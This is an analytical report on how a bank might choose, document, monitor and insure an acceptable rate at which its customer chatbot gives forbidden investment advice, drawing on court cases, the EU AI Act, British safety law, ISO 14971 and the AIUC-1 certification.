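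OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments she made.

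The two sides disagree most sharply about intent. OpenAI maintains that software which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that the intent lies with OpenAI itself, which trained the model and knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. The insurer also cites OpenAI's account of a hacking incident, in which the company described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answers that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome.

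A low escape rate would help OpenAI more against some claims than others. Inducing someone to break a contract requires intent, so effective safeguards against legal advice would suggest that OpenAI did not want the breach. They would also help against the claim about court process, which rests on OpenAI having knowingly helped. A low rate would help less against the licensing claim, because the statute has no exception for companies that practise law only rarely. OpenAI has chosen a better defence to that claim by arguing that software does not practise law when it helps a person represent herself.

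Kalish points out that Nippon Life did not rely on the Illinois statute on corporations, which seems to fit OpenAI better. The court may therefore decide the licensing claim on narrow grounds. The case was still pending in October 2026, and the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion.

The answers that Dela Torre allegedly received were probably not escapes in the bank's sense, because Nippon Life itself alleges that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit the use of ChatGPT for legal advice until 29 October 2025. Companies would learn more from a ruling against OpenAI about whether a chatbot may help with a lawsuit than about how many mistakes a court will forgive in a chatbot that should refuse.

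### How much a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer is most useful in a negligence case. If the bank's assistant clearly warns a customer beside its answer that it has not considered her circumstances, the bank can argue that she should not have relied on the answer. An answer that uses her age and savings would undermine that warning, as it would under the FCA's test.

The same problem arises even when a company publishes the right answer elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have read it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another.

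Terms of service are also weaker when the advice harms someone other than the user. OpenAI told the court in Chicago that its users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Dela Torre may have accepted those terms, but Nippon Life, which had to respond to her filings, is suing over its own losses.

Terms might matter more under the amended New York bill, because an operator is not liable when the user intentionally circumvents them. If a company's terms prohibit users from asking for personal legal advice, the company could argue that anyone who asks is circumventing the terms. The terms would then work almost like a disclaimer, which the bill does not accept. A court might answer that a user who has never read the terms cannot intentionally circumvent them. The bank would be safer relying on the exemption only for people who attack its safeguards, not for the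 61-year-old who asks her question ten times.

### Laws that expect some risk to remain

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach of managed risk for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep a risk management process running for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
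2. estimate how serious they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse;
3. revise the estimates using data collected after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks, starting with changes to the design.

The risk that remains after this, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. A measured escape rate with an upper bound fits this requirement well, and a promise that the model will never give the advice would add nothing.

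The Act does not set a threshold. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, the provider first assesses its own system, and the authorities can challenge the result later. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same rate. A provider that picked its threshold after seeing the test results would violate the article, however good the results were.

Most chatbots that must avoid certain advice fall outside Article 9. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing whether people are creditworthy and setting prices for life and health insurance. They also include AI in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, which can cover medical software. An assistant that only explains a bank's services is not high-risk, although the bank would have to tell customers in the EU that they were talking to an AI system. If the bank also used it to decide who gets a loan,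 Article 9 would apply.

It would not apply yet, however. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. Amendments in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

NIST's AI risk framework also assumes that some risk will remain, but it is voluntary. It defines "risk tolerance" as how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because this depends on the use, the organisation and the law. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and trying to do so takes resources away from the more serious ones.

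Following the framework gives a bank a good way to document its reasoning, which could help it show reasonable care, but it does not permit the bank to break a ban. NIST treats legal requirements as limits on an organisation's risk tolerance, so a bank under an absolute prohibition cannot set its tolerance at 50 violations a month.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has focused more on what happens to the customer than on how a bank manages the risk. In its 2023 report on chatbots, the bureau warned that banks could break federal consumer law if a chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right. The report is not binding, but the laws it discusses are, and they apply to chatbots as they do to call centres. The bureau named no acceptable error rate. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that she could not dispute a charge, it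 would help the bank little to show that the chatbot had told 999 others correctly.

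## Choosing the acceptable rate

Neither negligence law nor the EU's AI Act sets a permitted escape rate, so the bank has to choose one and be ready to defend it. It can take the decision in six steps:

1. Rank the kinds of restricted advice by severity.
2. Estimate the harm from one escape of each kind, and from one false block.
3. Find the limits that no saving can offset.
4. Compare the available safeguards and set an acceptance threshold for each kind of advice.
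5. Name the person who signs the decision.
6. Record the evidence for it.

### What one escape costs

At the current cut-off, the bank expects 50 escapes a month. Suppose its staff read a sample, sort the escapes by severity, and estimate how much worse off each customer is than she would have been without the answer.

| Severity | Example of the advice | Escapes a month | Average loss | Total loss |
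|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | "The Cautious Fund would suit you" | 44 | £250 | £11,000 |
| Serious | Move most of a pension into shares just before retiring | 5 | £5,000 | £25,000 |
| Severe | Put everything into one company, or borrow to invest | 1 | £64,000 | £64,000 |

An escape costs a customer £2,000 on average, but a single escape causes 64% of the losses. Many mild escapes harm nobody, because the fund mentioned suits the customer.

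A medical study gives some idea of how far escapes can outnumber harms. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recent language models and four AI search tools for clinicians on 100 cases, adapted from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 (taking the action could do severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could do severe harm). A company that banned medical advice would count nearly every useful answer in this test as an escape, but the answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test.

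Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, the study's closest equivalent to a blanket refusal. That adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. The figure probably overstates the harm of refusing, because a chatbot that refuses can still send the patient to a doctor, and the cases came from doctors who already thought they needed help. The AI systems' rates may also be too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The study compared answers with experts' ratings and did not follow patients.

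The bank's false blocks are omissions too. A customer who cannot find out what a bond is may leave her savings in an account that pays almost nothing. Suppose a false block costs £3 on average, £1 in staff time for the bank and £2 in losses for the customer. Financial advisers could rate a sample of escapes and false blocks on one scale, as the physicians did.

A company that puts a price on its customers' losses has a reason to set it low. If only one customer in ten complains and receives compensation, an escape costs the bank £200, although it costs customers £2,000. Ford did something similar in the 1970s when it studied a change to its cars' fuel systems. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that Ford valued a death by fire at $200,000, roughly what a victim's estate typically received in court. At that value, the change would have brought benefits of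 only $49.6 million, against a cost of $137.5 million.

The economist Viscusi thinks companies should make such comparisons but considers Ford's price far too low, because court awards mainly replace lost income. US transport officials valued each death prevented at $9.1 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death.

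A company can take such values from outside sources. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, based its figure of about £1 million per death on one from the transport department, according to its report *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). No official figure exists for a bad fund recommendation, but the bank can count the customer's full loss whether or not she complains and ask someone outside the product team to check the estimate.

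### Limits that no saving can offset

Before anyone compares costs, the bank's lawyers should identify the rules it must obey even if breaking them would save money. If a statute forbids every answer of a certain kind, the bank would have to use only approved sentences on that subject or leave it out.

HSE applies a similar idea to physical danger, dividing risks into three regions. Nobody may run an activity in the *unacceptable* region, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. In the *tolerable* region, people accept the risk for its benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the *broadly acceptable* region usually need no further action. For the risk of death, HSE puts the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have to bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The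 lower boundary is 1 in a million a year. HSE describes these numbers as guidelines, not rigid limits.

The upper boundary applies to each individual, which partly answers the objection that averages hide who gets hurt. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that inspectors should judge individual risk by the hypothetical people at greatest risk. In the late 1990s, for example, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from a gas explosion, fire or poisoning. That was low enough to be broadly acceptable, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a greater danger, so HSE acted against those landlords.

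The bank could adopt a limit of this kind, for example that no identifiable group of customers may face more than a 1% chance of an escape in one conversation. The average of 0.25% is well below this limit, but the worried customer who asks ten times would face a chance of about 2.5% if the replies are independent. The bank could comply by passing her to a member of staff after the fourth reply, when her chance is still just under 1%.

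### The price of a stricter cut-off

The engineers could reduce escapes by moving to the low cut-off. Suppose a pilot shows that it leaves 20 escapes a month, not the 10 they expected from their test set, while the current cut-off still leaves 50. The stricter setting would prevent 30 escapes a month but raise false blocks from 4,995 to 19,980. At £3 each, the price of each avoided escape is

(19,980 − 4,995) × £3 / 30 ≈ £1,500.

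The simplest decision rule is to add up the average costs of each option, which gives its *expected loss*, and choose the option with the lowest total. The result here depends on how much the bank thinks an escape costs.

| Cost of one escape | Monthly total, current cut-off | Monthly total, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| £200, the bank's own payments | **£24,985** | £63,940 |
| £2,000, the customers' losses | £114,985 | **£99,940** |
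| £20,000, including a regulator's penalty | £1,014,985 | **£459,940** |

The bank would keep the current cut-off if it counted only its own payments, but would choose the stricter one if it counted what customers lose.

In the bottom row, a fine of £10.8 million spread over a year's 600 escapes adds £18,000 to the cost of each. But if the regulator would impose the same fine for 240 escapes, the fine is no reason to choose the stricter cut-off, and the bank should leave it out of this comparison. Regulators may also respond more to one shocking case than to a rate. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of such activities, even though few people had died in them before.

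The stricter cut-off might also remove most of the assistant's value for questions about investments. The 19,980 false blocks could include all 19,000 monthly conversations in which customers would get only permitted information about investments. The bank would then nearly have banned the assistant from discussing investments, which it could have done more cheaply with approved sentences.

Expected loss is also the same for 50 losses of £2,000 as for a single loss of £100,000, although the single loss could ruin somebody's retirement. The bank can often deal with this by aiming a safeguard at the worst cases. Suppose the engineers add a narrow filter that detects only advice to borrow, or to put everything into one investment. If it catches 90% of the severe cases that the main filter misses and wrongly blocks 200 conversations, it prevents losses of £57,600 a month, and the blocked conversations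 cost £600.

With the narrow filter in place, the remaining escapes cost customers £42,400 a month, or about £860 each. The stricter cut-off would prevent 60% of that, £25,440, if it reduced all three kinds of escape equally, but it would cost £44,955 in extra false blocks. The bank would therefore now do better to keep the current cut-off. The stricter one had looked worthwhile because the earlier calculation averaged over different kinds of escape.

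### When the cheapest option is not good enough

Expected loss compares whole systems, while the Hand formula for negligence looks at one precaution at a time and compares its burden with the expected harm it would prevent. Hand (1947) used it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs to pump out the water. Hand ruled that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, since an attendant must be free to leave the barge at times.

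By this test, the bank may decline the stricter cut-off, because its burden of £44,955 exceeds its benefit of £25,440. But the bank would find it very hard to justify leaving out the narrow filter, which has a burden of £600 and a benefit of £57,600. A bank can therefore choose a sensible overall rate and still be negligent for omitting one cheap precaution.

British safety law requires many employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive has no formula for how large the disproportion must be, but believes that it should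 be larger for greater risks. Whether the employer can afford the precaution is irrelevant. If several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper. An employer also cannot assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it.

This duty concerns health and safety, so it doesn't cover investment advice, but the bank could apply the test voluntarily. The stricter cut-off costs about 1.8 times what it saves, which is probably not grossly disproportionate. On a first reading, the bank would therefore have to adopt the stricter cut-off under this test.

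However, much of the cost falls on other customers. If a measure moves risk from the same hazard onto other people, HSE counts the added risk against the measure's benefit. Both groups here arguably face the same hazard, which is making a poor decision about their savings. The extra false blocks would cost customers 14,985 × £2 = £29,970, more than the £25,440 that the avoided escapes would save them. Customers as a group would be worse off, so ALARP gives no reason to adopt the stricter cut-off.

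That conclusion depends heavily on the £2. If a false block cost customers £1 and the bank £1, customers would gain £10,455 a month overall and the bank would pay £14,985. The cost would be 1.4 times the benefit, and ALARP would probably require the stricter setting. The bank should find out what happens to people whose questions it blocks before it relies on either answer.

### Writing the thresholds down

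Medical device manufacturers have long had to put such decisions in writing. Under ISO 14971, their international standard for risk management, they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A sample policy from the training company Medical Device HQ requires the manufacturer to reduce each risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk, and to reach a level marked as acceptable in a table.

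Tables of this kind sort risks by severity and frequency. In a simple example from OpenRegulatory's *FMEA, Part 1*, temporary pain is acceptable even when frequent, and death is unacceptable even when rare. The manufacturer has to decide which of the cases in between are acceptable. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, says the standard does not require a table. It also says that European auditors object to green "acceptable" zones because manufacturers in Europe must keep reducing even small risks, while the US Food and Drug Administration expects a table.

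A table shows which risks need attention, but a team can manipulate it by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If the bank split serious advice into ten subjects, each might look rare enough to accept, so the bank also needs a limit for all ten combined. Guidance on ISO 14971 from the Bureau of Indian Standards likewise gives overall residual risk its own heading, separate from the criteria for accepting individual risks.

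The bank might set the thresholds below. All the rates are for ordinary conversations that invite advice, with both filters running, and the bank tests each new version on 10,000 such conversations.

| Kind of advice | Expected escape rate | Acceptance threshold | Most escapes allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.25% | 0.4% | 29 |
| Serious | 0.025% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Severe | 0.0005% | Target of zero | 0 |

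The right-hand column gives the largest number of escapes at which the bank can still be 95% confident of meeting the threshold. The bank allows no escapes for severe advice.

The first two thresholds are well above the expected rates to allow for chance variation in the test results. If the bank set the overall threshold at 0.25%, an assistant that performed exactly as expected would fail about 19 times out of 20. At 0.4%, it passes more than 80% of the time, but the bank has to accept that the true number of escapes could be as high as 80 a month. A larger test would allow a lower threshold. The adversarial escape rate needs its own threshold.

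Some people will object that no rate is acceptable for certain kinds of advice. A policy that accepted one ruined pensioner a month would treat her ruin as a planned loss, and the objection is stronger still for a chatbot that might encourage a user to harm herself. The bank can agree and set a *target* of zero, which means it never treats such advice as normal. If the chatbot gives it anyway, the bank investigates, compensates the customer and suspends investment answers until it understands the cause.

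Unlike a target of zero, a *guarantee* of zero is a prediction that no severe escape will happen. The bank doesn't have the evidence to make that prediction. Even 10,000 tests without a severe escape would only rule out rates above 0.03%, or six a month. The bank's board should see that figure next to the target, so that nobody mistakes the target for a forecast.

If the board cannot accept even the possibility of six a month, it has to gather much stronger evidence or remove the capability. One of the Johner Institute's sample policies forbids any device that creates a risk of catastrophic harm such as death, and the institute notes that a manufacturer with this rule might be unable to sell some devices. A bank with an equivalent rule might have to go back to approved sentences whenever a customer mentions a pension. It should still count the customers who needed an answer and did not get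 one. Amer and colleagues argue that examining what a safeguard withholds is more important when the stakes are higher.

### Who decides, and who signs

Product owners know that customers rephrase the question, phone the bank or give up after a false block, and they will often argue that £3 is too low an estimate of the cost. At £10 per false block, the stricter cut-off would cost about £5,000 for each escape it avoids, instead of £1,500. Risk officers, who read the complaints, may reply that escapes also cost more than anyone has counted. Following up a few hundred customers affected by each type of error would settle much of this argument.

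Engineers supply the escape rate at each cut-off and its margin of error. They tend to clash with the lawyers over the word "never", and with risk officers who want a threshold too low for any affordable test to confirm. Lawyers know which answers the law forbids outright. They also know how a judge might later read the bank's files, so they often want less in writing than the risk officers do.

None of these groups should be able to set the acceptable rate alone, but one person has to sign off on it. ISO 14971 makes top management responsible for defining the policy. Agreement in a meeting is a poor substitute for that person's signature. Viscusi describes what people at General Motors called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a safety meeting nodded at a proposed action, knowing that nobody would carry it out. At the time, some GM cars had an ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths.

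A signature means little if the person signing cannot refuse. Amer and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough information and time, and the authority to revise or stop the activity, and that a human approval step does not provide these by itself. The bank should choose an executive who can switch the assistant off and whose bonus doesn't depend on its launch. If an engineer or risk officer disagrees with the decision, the bank should record the objection and the executive's reply.

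### When the record reaches a court

A customer's lawyer could make the bank look terrible by producing a document that says it accepts up to 80 escapes a month. The classic warning is the case of the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981) gives a California appeals court's account of the case. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a motorway, and the car behind hit it at about 30 miles an hour, driving its fuel tank forward. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

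Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could leak at about 20 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe in a collision like this one. The test results had passed up through the same managers who approved the design, so their signatures helped to prove that the company's leaders knew about them. The court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

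The trial judge told the jury that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. Ford had to answer for knowingly leaving a grave danger in place when it could have removed most of it for a few dollars. Its well-known calculation, which valued each death at $200,000, had little to do with this crash because, as Viscusi points out, it concerned fires after rollovers.

A bank that accepts some mild escapes after installing every cheap safeguard is in a much better position than Ford was, but a jury may not see the difference. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered versions of a car accident. They were no less likely to favour punitive damages when the company had made a sound analysis of costs and benefits. They set higher penalties when the company had used a higher value for a life, as government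 agencies do, apparently because that value gave them a large number to start from.

Juries are less of a concern for the bank because in Britain a judge sitting alone decides almost all claims of this kind. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that American state judges were less inclined than members of the public to expect zero risk.

Writing nothing down is also risky. Air Canada lost its chatbot case partly because it had no evidence of the care it had taken. General Motors told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and its 315-page report on the ignition switch mentions no safety study of it. Viscusi suspects that the company avoided analysing risks because of earlier lawsuits, though nobody has proved this. At $9.1 million per life, preventing the 13 deaths alone would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost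 of a recall, so a proper analysis would have favoured the recall.

Viscusi wants the law to protect companies that analyse risks honestly, but the bank can't count on that protection when it writes its file. The file should contain the rule, the test results with their margins of error, and the source of every cost estimate. It should list the safeguards the bank rejected and the price of each, because a customer's lawyer will look for the equivalent of the $15.30 repair. It should also show what the bank did for customers who received advice they should not have had, because a bank that recorded 50 escapes a month and contacted none of those customers will struggle to persuade a judge that it took the number seriously.

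## Monitoring, certification and insurance after release

The executive who signs the bank's file approves one version of the assistant, based on tests with recent questions and under current law. The version, the questions and the law can all change while the assistant is in use, so the bank has to keep measuring the risk. It may also want outsiders to check its work or to bear some of the cost when the assistant fails.

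### Why an accepted rate expires

The developer may replace the model, and the bank's own engineers will edit the instructions and adjust the filter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, says changes to the system should prompt a new assessment. Its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the international Financial Stability Board, also lists new groups of customers, growth in use and new threats as reasons to reassess.

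The number of escapes can rise even if the rate stays the same, because customers may start more conversations that invite advice. Suppose a fall in share prices doubles these conversations from 20,000 to 40,000 a month. At a rate of 0.25%, the assistant would produce 100 escapes instead of 50. An alarm based only on the rate would not go off, so the bank should also set a limit on the total.

Changes in the law can alter the rate even if the assistant stays the same. The FCA's rules on limited scope advice take effect in June 2027. If the bank's lawyers then rewrite their own rule, some previously permitted answers may become escapes, or the reverse. Reviewers would have to relabel the old test answers before comparing the old rate with the new one.

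### Reading a sample each month

The bank approved the assistant expecting an escape rate of 0.25%, with an acceptance threshold of 0.4%. Each month, its reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 of the 20,000 advice-seeking conversations to check whether the rate has risen. At 0.25%, the sample contains five escapes on average. The bank sets an alarm at 10 escapes.

The number of escapes in the sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* is

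e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The chance of 10 or more is 3.2% when λ is 5, and 54% when the rate has doubled and λ is 10. There will therefore be a false alarm about once every two and a half years, but the alarm will miss a doubled rate in almost half of months. If the assistant is exactly at its acceptance threshold, the alarm will sound in 28% of months.

The bank could lower the alarm threshold to eight escapes. It would then catch a doubled rate in 78% of months, but false alarms would rise to 13% of months, or between one and two a year. With a larger sample, the bank would catch a doubled rate more often without adding false alarms.

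| Conversations read each month | Escapes expected at 0.25% | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 17 | 2.7% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 15 | 23 | 3.3% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 35 | 3.4% | 99% |

Smaller increases are much harder to detect. If the rate rose by 50%, even the sample of 6,000 would trigger the alarm only about half the time.

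The larger sample is worth its cost only if the rate jumps often. With 2,000 conversations a month, the bank takes 1.8 months on average to notice a doubled rate, and with 6,000 it takes 1.1. A doubled rate costs customers an extra £42,400 a month, so the larger sample saves them about £32,000 each time the rate doubles. If reading a conversation costs £2.50 in staff time, the extra 4,000 cost £10,000 a month, so the larger sample would pay for itself only if the rate doubled nearly four times a year. The bank would do better to read 2,000 conversations in quiet months and 6,000 after it changes the model, the instructions or the filter.

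### What the sample misses

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding the worst advice. With the narrow filter running, the bank expects one severe escape every ten months, and a random sample of one conversation in ten would include a severe escape only about once every eight years. The bank therefore has to search for severe escapes, for example by having a strong model read all 20,000 conversations and pass anything suspicious to a person. The bank should leave escapes found this way out of the monthly count, because the alarm level was calculated for a random sample.

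Customers' reports can also reveal severe escapes and wordings that nobody thought to test, but they are a poor measure of how often escapes happen. A customer who liked the advice has no reason to report it, and may not know that the bank forbids the model to give it. She is most likely to complain after her investment has fallen, which could be a year later. The bank should act on a single credible report of severe advice, but it should not treat a month without complaints as evidence that escapes are rare.

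### Retesting and stopping

Each new version has to pass the same test of 10,000 conversations as the first. It is harder to decide which changes count as a new version. Under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, companies are expected to define the changes that need approval, and one example given is a 10% change in performance on evaluations. That threshold would be far too loose for the bank's filter. If the share of advice it catches fell from 95% to 85%, the number of cases it misses would triple from 50 a month to 150. The bank should instead set its limit on how much advice the filter misses.

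A version that passes can still behave differently with real customers, so the bank could first release it to one customer in ten. That group would have about 2,000 advice-seeking conversations a month, and reviewers could read them all. This would take the same work as reading the usual sample and give the same chance of catching a doubled escape rate, but the doubling would cause about five extra escapes in a month instead of 50.

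A bank that rents a model from a developer may not know when the developer changes it. The bank can request a fixed version, and it can also ask the model the same few hundred questions every day. If many of the answers suddenly change, the model has probably changed.

The bank should decide what would make it stop using the model before anything goes wrong, because after an alarm the product owner can always argue, sometimes correctly, that the sample was unlucky.

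| Event | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| 10 or more escapes in the monthly sample of 2,000 | Read another 4,000 conversations within a week |
| 15 or more escapes in those 4,000 | Use only approved sentences on investments until a new version passes the full test |
| One confirmed severe escape | Do the same at once, then investigate and compensate the customer |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or use approved sentences until the new one passes |
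| The lawyers change the rule | Relabel the test answers and measure the rate again |

The second sample makes the bank less likely to stop a sound service. At the accepted rate, both samples would reach their limits in fewer than 0.3% of months. If the rate had doubled, the second sample would confirm it about 90% of the time.

AIUC-1 requires a written plan for responding to outputs that cause customers significant harm, with a named person responsible. Its examples of immediate steps include freezing the system and notifying customers. AIUC also recommends testing whether staff can actually pause a system. The bank could test this by switching to approved sentences for an hour on a quiet morning.

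### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

An outside certificate might reassure customers or a regulator that the bank is doing all this properly. AIUC-1 is one of the few standards that deal directly with what an AI agent tells people. The July 2026 version requires a company to take measures against *out-of-scope outputs*, which are answers outside the system's purpose, such as political discussion or healthcare advice. The company must also appoint outside experts to test for them at least every three months. The standard lists financial advice as an example of a high-risk use that a company might include in its own catalogue of risks, and it also requires outside tests of such risks every three months. The bank could therefore have its ban on investment advice tested under AIUC-1 if it put the ban in its catalogue.

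These tests require qualified testers, a defined scope, and records of the results and repairs, but they have no numerical pass rate. The certificate would therefore not show that the assistant met a particular escape rate. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in AIUC, that much of the standard concerns disclosure. A hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks, so AIUC leaves the final judgement to the buyer.

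That is reasonable, but it means a buyer has to read the test report, not just check for a certificate. According to Kvist, a first round of tests sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25% for certain kinds of attack, and repairs often reduce these by 90%. A 25% failure rate would still be 2.5% after such a reduction. A buyer would also need to know whether the later tests used new attacks or repeated the ones the company had just made repairs for.

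An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, with technical tests every quarter. If the bank's escape rate doubled the day after one test, the assistant could produce 150 extra escapes before the next. Live monitoring would catch this sooner, but output monitoring is optional under AIUC-1. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also notes that AIUC has published no procedure for when a company fails a quarterly test.

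The certificate applies to a specific system. AIUC warns that a supplier's certificate does not show that a bank has set up the supplier's product properly. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides what to include. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A certificate for the bank's payments assistant, for example, would not cover its investment answers.

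### One firm, several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this to companies paying agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason to be lenient, especially if those companies can go to a competitor.

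AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if the agents it certifies cause large losses, whereas a rating agency risked little beyond its reputation. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers funded around 1900 to test electrical products after faulty ones had caused house fires.

The reply is only partly convincing, because AIUC does not pay the claims. It is a managing general agent, so it designs and prices policies while partner insurers cover the losses. Rajiv Dattani, its other founder on the podcast, said the insurers will tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies. AIUC could therefore lose income and partners after large losses, but it would not have to compensate anyone from its own funds. The incentive is also weaker when a company buys a certificate without insurance, or when harms never lead to a claim.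 If 45 of the bank's 50 customers never complain, their losses do not affect the insurer's profit or AIUC's pay.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in certification. It also warns that relying on a few certifiers could create false confidence across many institutions at once. The bank could reduce the problem by asking a separate firm with nothing to gain from the insurance to read a sample of its conversations.

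### What triggers a payment

Liability insurance normally pays when someone claims against the policyholder and the policy covers the loss. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, gives the example of a bank's financial assistant that misquotes tax information to a customer. The customer would have to discover her loss and make a claim, and the bank and the insurer might then spend months arguing over who was responsible.

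Another kind of policy, called *parametric*, pays a fixed sum when a specified event occurs. Dattani thinks this approach suits AI because testers can establish whether a system behaved as intended. For advice, however, the parties would first have to agree on a definition, a way of drawing the sample and a reviewer they both trust.

Suppose a policy pays the bank £100,000 if an independent review of 6,000 conversations finds 23 or more escapes. At the accepted rate, this would happen by chance in 3.3% of reviews, so the insurer would have to charge at least £3,300 per review. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate has doubled, the expected payment is

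(0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.92) × £100,000 ≈ £12,200.

A *performance warranty* works similarly, except that the developer makes the promise. It might agree to refund part of its fee if the assistant fails the review. Kvist says that some AI companies already offer financial guarantees, but a small company may not have enough money to honour them. An insurer can back such a guarantee.

### How a failure rate enters the price

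To price liability insurance, an insurer needs to know how often the system fails, how many failures lead to claims, and how much each claim costs. The bank's 600 escapes a year cost customers about £509,000. If one customer in ten claims, the insurer can expect to pay about £51,000. If it spends 60% of each premium on claims and keeps the rest for expenses and profit, it will charge about £85,000.

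If the bank's tests can rule out only rates above 0.4%, a cautious insurer might assume a rate of 0.4%, rather than the bank's best estimate, and charge £136,000. A larger test could then reduce the premium by more than the test costs.

AIUC's founders want insurers to use red-teaming results in their pricing models. This would help where insurers have no record of past losses, but they would also need the escape rate among ordinary customers, who account for most of the bank's escapes.

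Losses that occur together are harder to price. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. An insurer can usually cover many houses because they seldom burn down together, but a faulty update to a popular model could, on the same day, affect every bank that uses it. Insurers can limit what they pay under each policy, which leaves the largest losses with the banks.

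### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so companies often assumed it was covered. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

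Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, five large insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-year.

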